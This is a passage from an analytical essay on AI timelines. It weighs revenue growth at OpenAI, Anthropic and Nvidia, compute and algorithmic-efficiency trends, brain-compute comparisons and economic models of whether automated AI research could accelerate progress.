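The two September figures for OpenAI caused some confusion. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the higher one, which had circulated for about a week. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* relays an explanation from a person familiar with the matter, who told the Financial Times that investors had tried to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures comparable, because Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon and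 Google make on its behalf and OpenAI doesn't. Such figures are also weak because they typically extrapolate a year's sales from a single month, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* explains.

OpenAI's revenue seems to have stopped growing for the moment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

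Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than almost any forecaster expected. It was $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third.

Those figures also show a smaller version of the slowdown that Erdil describes. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Over a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue about 36 times, and the third-quarter rate between four and five times. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if the trend of the previous months continued. He meant this to illustrate how extreme the growth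 was, and the trend broke within one quarter.

Even so, Anthropic is growing much faster than Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the company's run-rate revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, a pace that doubles revenue in a little over five months. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect this pace to last. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* cites a revenue target of $190 to $200 billion for 2028, which implies a doubling roughly every 16 months from now on. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

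### Whether chip sales have run ahead

OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's $81 billion add up to about $131 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre business now sells chips and related equipment at a rate of $430 billion a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since technology companies also use these chips in their own products, and many smaller firms sell AI. But starting Erdil's calculation from $131 billion puts the target 7.3 doublings away instead of 5.4. Reaching it would then take about seven years with constant annual doubling and about 29 years on the slowing curve, slightly longer than the estimate based on Nvidia's revenue in early 2025.

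Wiblin estimates that the AI sector will invest about $600 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres, and that these will have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return, because chips have a limited lifespan. AI companies still earn far less than that. If their income doesn't rise enough, Nvidia's customers will cut their orders, and its earlier revenue will turn out to have reflected what investors hoped AI would earn.

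Some of the money that pays for chips also comes from the companies that sell them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's guarantees for other firms could cost it up to $118 billion. Of that, $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Nvidia has also made $32 billion of agreements to sell hardware to "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, and take a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a plan for Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, among others, to put $26 billion into Anthropic. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, almost all for computing.

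Such deals let chip sales grow for a while without matching growth in what final customers pay. But they don't show that the sales will collapse, because a supplier may finance a buyer it expects to prosper. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it was a year earlier, while Nvidia's had doubled. If AI companies' income keeps growing faster than chip sales, the gap between the two will close.

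### Revenue per chip

Another reason Erdil expected a slowdown was that all the growth in AI revenue had come from using more chips. In early 2025 the world's AI data centres held the equivalent of a few million H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and he put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. He found that this figure had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT appeared, even though AI had become much more capable. If it remains constant, revenue can grow only as fast as the supply of computing power.

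A rough repeat of the estimate still gives revenue of around $10,000 a year per chip. According to Wiblin, the world's available computing power triples every year, so it should be about five times what it was when Erdil wrote. If the industry's revenue was $25 billion then, the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic now earn is also about five times as much. The $25 billion figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and other AI companies' sales would raise the current total. But revenue per chip has probably not risen many times over, which is what Erdil expected.

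Rental prices for chips suggest a more favourable picture for AI. Wiblin notes that the cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but in 2026 the rent for an H100 rose, even though newer chips are far better. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on prices collected by the firm Silicon Data, puts it just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites October figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which show that rents for newer chips have risen more since January, by 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, compared with 35% for the H100.

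These rental prices are noisy. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 within a month. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Higher rents for the same chip can mean that an hour of its time has become more valuable to renters, but a shortage can also raise rents. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* attributes much of the increase in hardware prices to scarce memory chips. One Nvidia workstation chip affected by the increase cost about $8,565 in March 2025 and now costs $16,000. Some renters are laboratories that train new models with investors' money, and they will pay more for a chip if they expect the next model to earn more,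 whatever the present one earns.

Anthropic's margins are more direct evidence. Wiblin reports that its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Each dollar spent on running them brings in $1.61 at a 38% margin and $3.33 at 70%. Revenue per dollar of inference compute therefore about doubled in a year, which goes against Erdil's expectation, at least for this company.

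The figure is much lower once we include training and research. PYMNTS puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $1.70 for every dollar spent on compute of all kinds. Higher prices for rented compute also offset part of the gain. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss that quarter largely to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under long-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

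### Whether revenue measures replaced labour

Even a perfect forecast of AI revenue would give the date of automation only if $20 trillion of revenue meant that AI had replaced $20 trillion of human work. There are reasons to think that revenue exceeds the value of the work replaced, and a strong reason to think it could fall short of it.

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens its models process. If a programmer spends $500 a month on tokens and keeps her job, perhaps writing more software, Anthropic's revenue rises but nobody loses wages. Asianet Newsable describes another case, in which other developers pay for Claude's answers to train their own models on them. Anthropic has tried to limit this practice, but gave no further detail in its amended filing on how much revenue comes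 from it. Nvidia's sales are an even less direct measure of replaced labour, because many of its chips are used to train models that have yet to do any work for a customer.

If AI is cheaper than human workers, however, it could replace them at a much lower level of revenue. If AI did every remote job in the world for a tenth of present wages, customers would pay $2 trillion a year, only about two doublings above Nvidia's current revenue. Even on Erdil's slowing curve, revenue would reach that level in under three years. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI completed the tasks in a well-known AI benchmark, mostly software tasks, for around 3% of what a person would cost. At that price, all remote work would bring in $600 billion a year.

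Nvidia's revenue is already not far below $600 billion, but AI doesn't do most remote work. So either the remaining work will cost far more than 3% of a human wage to do with AI, or much of today's spending isn't for replacing people. Erdil would favour the first explanation, since he expects AI's cost advantage to shrink on harder jobs. If he is wrong, competition could push prices so low that AI automates remote work long before anyone's revenue reaches $20 trillion, and his method would give a date much too late.

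### Growth rates to watch by 2028

By October 2028, Nvidia's annualised revenue would be about $1.9 trillion if it doubled every year and about $1.5 trillion on the slowing curve restarted from today. A rise in chip prices could hide a difference that small. The growth rate over the preceding year distinguishes the curves better, since it would be about 100% with constant doubling and about 62% on the slowing curve. If revenue instead keeps rising by $235 billion a year, as it did in the year to October 2026, growth will have fallen to about 34%.

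Growth of 100% or more through 2028, without large price rises, would therefore favour full automation of remote work in the early 2030s. Growth of 60% or less would favour Erdil's longer timeline. Growth near 80%, close to Nvidia's forecast for the coming financial year, would favour neither. A slowdown would be weaker evidence against the compounding view if a chip shortage caused it, or if AI companies were using their best systems mainly for their own research, since neither would mean that demand for AI was weak.

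The revenue of AI companies is also worth watching. If the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled every year from $131 billion, it would reach $600 billion at about the end of 2028. Wiblin thinks the investment made in 2026 alone requires that much revenue, and by then the data centres built in 2027 and 2028 will also have to earn back their cost.

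## Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Customers buy more AI as it improves, and it improves mainly because developers use more computing power and find methods that need less of it. Computing power and the efficiency of these methods are easier to measure than AI's ability to do a job, so they can help show whether the slowdown that gradualists expect has begun.

### Growth rates of the hardware

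Most of the figures below come from *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes running estimates of how fast AI hardware is growing. The figure for the largest data centre comes from separate Epoch AI data and covers the period since August 2024.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5 times | 5.2 months |
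| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, after inflation | 1.5 times | 1.7 years |

Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If it kept growing at this rate until 2030, leading models would use about 3,000 times as much as they did when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out.

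The compute used in the largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. These runs need five times as much compute each year, while chip makers sell only two and a half times as much computing power. Developers have made up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips to train one model and by training for longer. They still have some room to do so, because the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year.

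Growth in chip sales has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

More of this growth comes from higher spending than from better chips. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much each year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. Even that assumes chips keep improving at their recent average rate, and the improvement has been uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

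The amount of work AI chips can do has also grown faster than their raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One likely reason is that agents depend heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year.

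### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more. The best-known one comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models in 2024. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on inference compute because it determines how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support. The main estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen. Tadepalli takes the fall in prices of models that anyone can download and removes the part due to better hardware. This gives a 3.2-fold improvement a year, but it is based on a small set of models over a short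 period. Pooling it with three estimates based on training lowers the central figure to 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

Chan and colleagues use a faster estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which better software alone halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months, about a sixfold improvement a year. The paper also includes a cruder check, which looks for newer models that match an earlier leading model with less training compute. This method, which the paper calls "quite unreliable", gives reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

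The disagreement is partly about what counts as performance. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which mostly reflects pretraining, the initial stage of training. Benchmark scores also reflect what developers do afterwards, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. By one estimate, the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run.

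Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer trying to match last year's best model already knows that it can be done, and can copy published methods or train on the older model's answers. The compute needed to catch up can therefore fall tenfold in a year even if the leaders' own methods improve much more slowly. Prices fall faster still. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but part of this drop comes from cheaper hardware and some may come from thinner profit margins.

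Models trained with better methods have usually had more compute as well, so estimates also depend on how much of the improvement an analyst credits to each. The critic Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this overlap could reduce the estimate of 22,000 by about a factor of ten. Spread over eleven years, that would lower the annual rate only from about 2.5 to 2.

Compounded over five years, a threefold annual improvement makes each unit of compute 243 times as effective, while a sixfold annual improvement makes it nearly 7,800 times as effective.

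### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, a kind of network that developers used for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, still short of 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

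They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's lead widened as the networks grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Suppose the avoidable part of a network's error is proportional to C⁻ᵃ for an LSTM and C⁻ᵇ for a transformer, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. An LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match a transformer trained with compute C, so the transformer's compute advantage grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b were 25% larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply this advantage by about 1.8, even with no new algorithms.

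Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute levels of 2023 and estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, increased it by another factor of 3.7. The benefits of these two changes depend on scale. Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress in algorithms might have increased efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

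These experiments support Erdil's claim that the most important software advances work only with large amounts of compute. If training compute stopped growing, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may struggle to discover such methods without large experiments, because a method that is valuable at scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

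These results also make the usual growth rates harder to interpret. A series of modern models trained with ever more compute improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to a standard transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their rate of improvement is zero. An analyst who projects the 63% rate forward may therefore be projecting an advantage over LSTMs, which hardly anyone still trains.

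However, the study extrapolates very far, from networks with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The total depends heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and few researchers have tuned LSTMs carefully at large sizes. The study includes no experiments on data. It also covers innovations only up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the work on reasoning models. Its total is also 6.5 times smaller than the one it was meant to explain.

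Tadepalli's figure for GPQA Diamond suggests that efficiency at a fixed level of performance has improved quickly in recent years. But small models can learn from the answers of large ones, so some of that gain may also depend on someone first training a large model. The compounding view depends mainly on how often automated researchers could find something as valuable as the transformer with the chips they already have. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale. One such discovery in eleven years is not enough to estimate how often people make them, let alone how often AI would.

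### Limits on supply around 2030

Limits on chip manufacturing are the first reason to expect growth in computing power to slow. AI companies have expanded so quickly partly because chip makers have diverted production from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be taking a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, leaving little more to divert. The number of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, is growing by only about 20% a year.

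A rough calculation shows how much the growth in AI computing power depends on diverting chip production from other uses. If factory capacity grows 1.2-fold a year and the computing power from each unit of capacity grows 1.5-fold, in line with performance per dollar, the total supply of computing power grows 1.8-fold. Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, so AI's share of production must be rising about 1.4-fold. If that share were a fifth today, it would reach 100% in less than five years. The starting share is only an illustration, and new machines can print more chips than old ones, but sales of AI computing power cannot outgrow the total supply indefinitely.

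Power and construction could also slow growth. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and is now near one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Four more years at that rate would take it to about 28 gigawatts. Companies can spread the load over several sites, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for 2028 should already be under construction. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another company opens something larger first, the record for computing capacity will take about eleven months to double, up from seven recently.

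Money also limits how fast computing power can grow. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year, so a developer that spends $1 billion on a model today would have to spend about $150 billion on its successor four years later. Few companies could pay that without the kind of revenue growth that Erdil doubts.

Training text is also running short. Training datasets have grown by about 2.5 times a year, but Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already rely on another method, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from the successes. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can often test a change immediately. In biology, where the test may be a slow laboratory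 experiment, the shortage of data could last much longer. The limit on text may therefore delay automated AI research only a little, but still delay AI that is better than people at everything.

Epoch AI expects the trends in training compute and cost to continue through 2030. This is compatible with Wiblin's argument, which is mostly about the years after that. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases 625-fold in four years. The same increase takes eleven years at 1.8-fold annual growth and sixteen years at 1.5-fold, which would be the rate if only chip performance per dollar improved.

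The effect of slower compute growth on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Suppose that these gains are proportional to the combined logarithmic growth of training compute, which increases fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency, which increases threefold. If compute growth fell to 1.8-fold a year and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by about nine points a year. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion, as it might if efficiency gains depend on scale, the index would rise by about five points a year, and it would take nearly three years to make the progress now made in one.

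A slowdown in compute growth around 2030 would support the gradual view only if AI had not already automated its own research. Developers would then have to continue with much slower growth, which would spread the remaining probability of automating AI research over a long period.

### Chips and brains

Erdil also estimates a wait of about 20 years by comparing chips with human brains. He considers it natural to expect AI to automate all remote work when its inference compute exceeds that of all human brains combined. He assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives roughly 10²⁵ for humanity. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, as many as four million brains.

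The gap was a factor of 2,500, or just over 11 doublings. The date at which chips close it depends mostly on spending.

| Growth of installed computing power | Chips match all human brains |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months from the end of 2024 | 2031 |
| Doubles every 9 months from the end of 2024 | 2033 |
| Spending on chips stops growing at the end of 2026 | around 2040 |

The seven-month rate is an older estimate from Epoch AI, and the nine-month rate assumes that the total stock of chips grows as fast as quarterly sales do now. The last row assumes that performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year.

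Erdil's own date is later because he includes a margin. If chip prices continue on their trend, he expects a dollar to buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 10²⁶ operations a second, ten times his figure for humanity. He calls that spending generous, and says it is unclear whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do. Without the margin, $1 trillion a year would be enough. Wiblin puts the AI sector's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, so on Erdil's price assumptions, chips could match humanity by 2045 even if spending hardly grew.

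The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations a second in 1999, ten times Erdil's figure. Using Kurzweil's figure would add 3.3 doublings, which would take two and a half years at one doubling every nine months, but more than five years if chip performance per dollar were the only source of growth. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100, the date would move by five years in the first case and eleven in the second.

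The choice of which brains to count matters about as much. Erdil is forecasting the automation of remote work, but his total includes children, farmers, retired people and people who are asleep. If a billion people did remote jobs for 40 hours a week and only those hours counted, their brains would average about 2.4 × 10²³ operations a second over the whole week, about a fortieth of his total for humanity. With computing power doubling every nine months, the chips would reach that figure in 2029.

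Matching the brain's computing power doesn't mean matching what it does, so few people would conclude from this evidence alone that AI will do all remote work in 2029. Erdil (2025) makes this point himself in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published seven weeks before his forecast. By the age of 30, or about a billion seconds, a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as many. Erdil concludes that developers' learning algorithms must still be worse than the brain's, since developers can already match its computing power and, for most tasks, its supply of data.

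He then tries to estimate when they might find a better one. He thinks AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and that evolution can't have used more than 10⁴⁵ to produce the brain. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, then a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the fifteen steps and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which comes from thermodynamics and gives little indication of how hard the search is.

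Evidence about the cost of running AI, rather than training it, is more mixed. An H100 performs about as many operations a second as Erdil estimates a brain does, and when he wrote, the AI industry's revenue per H100 was close to the average person's output. He took this as a sign that AI wasn't vastly more productive than people for the same amount of compute. Chan and colleagues are more favourable to AI. They estimate about 20 million artificial researchers for OpenAI alone, while Erdil's method equates all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2024 with only four million brains. But Erdil rejects their assumption that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

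### The cost of harder tasks

Erdil's reason is Moravec's paradox. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of web research and report writing that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work for which evolution has better prepared people. Reasoning models and agents seemed to confirm this in 2025, because they generated large amounts of hidden text before each answer or action.

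Wiblin argued in January 2026 that AI was becoming uneconomical. The best evidence against this is that Redwood Research's figure for the cost of AI, around 3% of the human cost, didn't rise as the tasks grew. AI systems now write chains of reasoning hundreds or thousands of times longer than they did a few years ago, but mostly because people give them larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Wiblin changed his mind partly because of Redwood's result.

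Redwood's analysis doesn't refute Erdil, however, because it is about the length of tasks and his claim is about the kind of task. The tasks come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and most involve writing software, which evolution didn't prepare people to do. A two-day programming task may be no more like managing a hospital ward than a two-minute one is. The analysis may also overestimate the cost of human labour. METR's testers didn't know the software they worked on, and Wiblin thinks somebody who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. In such cases the AI would cost about 30% as much as the person.

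AI that starts out as expensive as a worker may become cheaper. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a task 3.2-fold a year, as on GPQA Diamond, and chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of the task falls nearly fivefold a year. At that rate, AI that cost ten times as much as a person would become cheaper than the person in about 18 months. If only the chips improved, it would take nearly six years. Moravec's paradox can therefore delay by decades the point at which AI becomes cheaper than people only if algorithms improve very slowly on the tasks the paradox covers, or if AI can't do those tasks at any price.

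### Separating compute from algorithms

Computing power and algorithmic efficiency have grown together for more than a decade, which makes it hard to tell how much one depends on the other. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of software progress from this period may include gains that larger computers made possible. A slowdown in chip supply would be a much better test of that dependence.

Suppose that by 2030 the training compute of leading models is growing less than twofold a year. If the compute needed to match the previous year's best performance still falls by a factor of three or more each year, better methods don't depend much on larger computers. That would favour the compounding view, since automated researchers could keep making progress with the chips they had. If efficiency gains instead shrink along with compute growth, the gradual view becomes much more likely. Analysts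 would have to measure efficiency gains among the leading developers, because companies that are catching up could still report large gains by learning from their rivals' models.

Continued growth in both computing power and algorithmic efficiency until 2030 would be weaker evidence, because a gradualist can accept it and still expect the remaining tasks to be much harder. The cost of AI relative to people on work other than programming would be a better test of whether those tasks are harder. If AI learned to manage projects or negotiate contracts and its cost stayed near 3% of a person's, that would count heavily against Erdil's use of Moravec's paradox. A rise towards 100%, followed by only a slow fall, would support it.

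## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

If the supply of chips stops growing quickly, further progress will depend on what researchers can do with the chips they have. Economists have built models of whether automated researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of computing power. In these models, any acceleration has to come from software, because they leave out the feedback loops that better hardware and a richer economy could create.

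### The growth equation

Most of the models adapt an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the benefit of adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate halves each time A doubles.

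While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E = kA for some constant k, because better software that halves the compute an artificial researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. Software progress can also make each artificial researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that E still rises in proportion to A in that case, an assumption they admit is questionable.

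Replacing E with kA turns the growth rate into

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement brings in too little extra research effort to make up for the harder ideas, and progress slows. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

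In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

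Modest changes to the exponents reverse the result. If λ is 0.73 and β is 1.0, each doubling takes 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take eight years.

| λ and β | r | Nine doublings (about 500-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1 | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.73 and 1.0 | 0.73 | 8 years | 75 years |

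In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the equation gives infinite software quality after 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

A λ of 1.40 is itself odd, because it means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if extra researchers never got in each other's way. Tadepalli rules out values above 1, and notes that r can be estimated from historical growth rates but λ and β can't be estimated separately. With the same r, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and more than three and a half years if λ is 0.5. So even if r is high enough for progress to accelerate, how soon anyone would notice depends on the gap between λ and β.

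The example also assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of artificial ones might speed up progress immediately, before any feedback. If that made the first doubling ten times shorter, nine doublings would take less than ten months even with an r of 0.73. An r below 1 therefore supports the gradual view only if this initial jump is small, for instance because the new researchers must wait for computing power.

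### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from the years when people did the research. If quality improves at a steady rate, r is the logarithmic growth rate of quality divided by that of research effort, as with Moore's law.

Tadepalli estimates that the number of staff at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. With the central estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.07. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely, however, so estimates of r do too. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, r would be about 2.1, and if it improved only 1.5-fold, r would be just under 0.5.

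Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by counting the different authors who published in a field. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also studied computer vision, and Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho studied chess programs.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
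| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Leading AI systems | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

In Ho and Whitfill's third area, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives the paper's range for r as 1 to 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, and all are well above the estimate of about a third for the whole economy, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1.

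The estimates may be too high because they may credit research with gains that depended on larger computers. If half the logarithmic growth behind Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models depended on larger computers, the figure would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95.

Other omissions would make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out what developers do after pretraining, such as giving a model better tools. Treating better AI as equivalent to more researchers may also understate its value, since many mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can. If so, research effort would rise faster than A.

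Author counts can be too low or too high, because a narrow definition of a field leaves out outsiders whose ideas contributed to it, and a broad one includes people whose work had nothing to do with it. The estimates also mostly measure training efficiency, while the number of artificial researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth they now use them to predict.

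### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The growth equation counts only labour as research effort, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common formula for combining the two, with equal weights, is

R = (½ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where R is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose K, L and R all start at 1, and then L grows while K stays fixed. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as the workforce grows. What remains is a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

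| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

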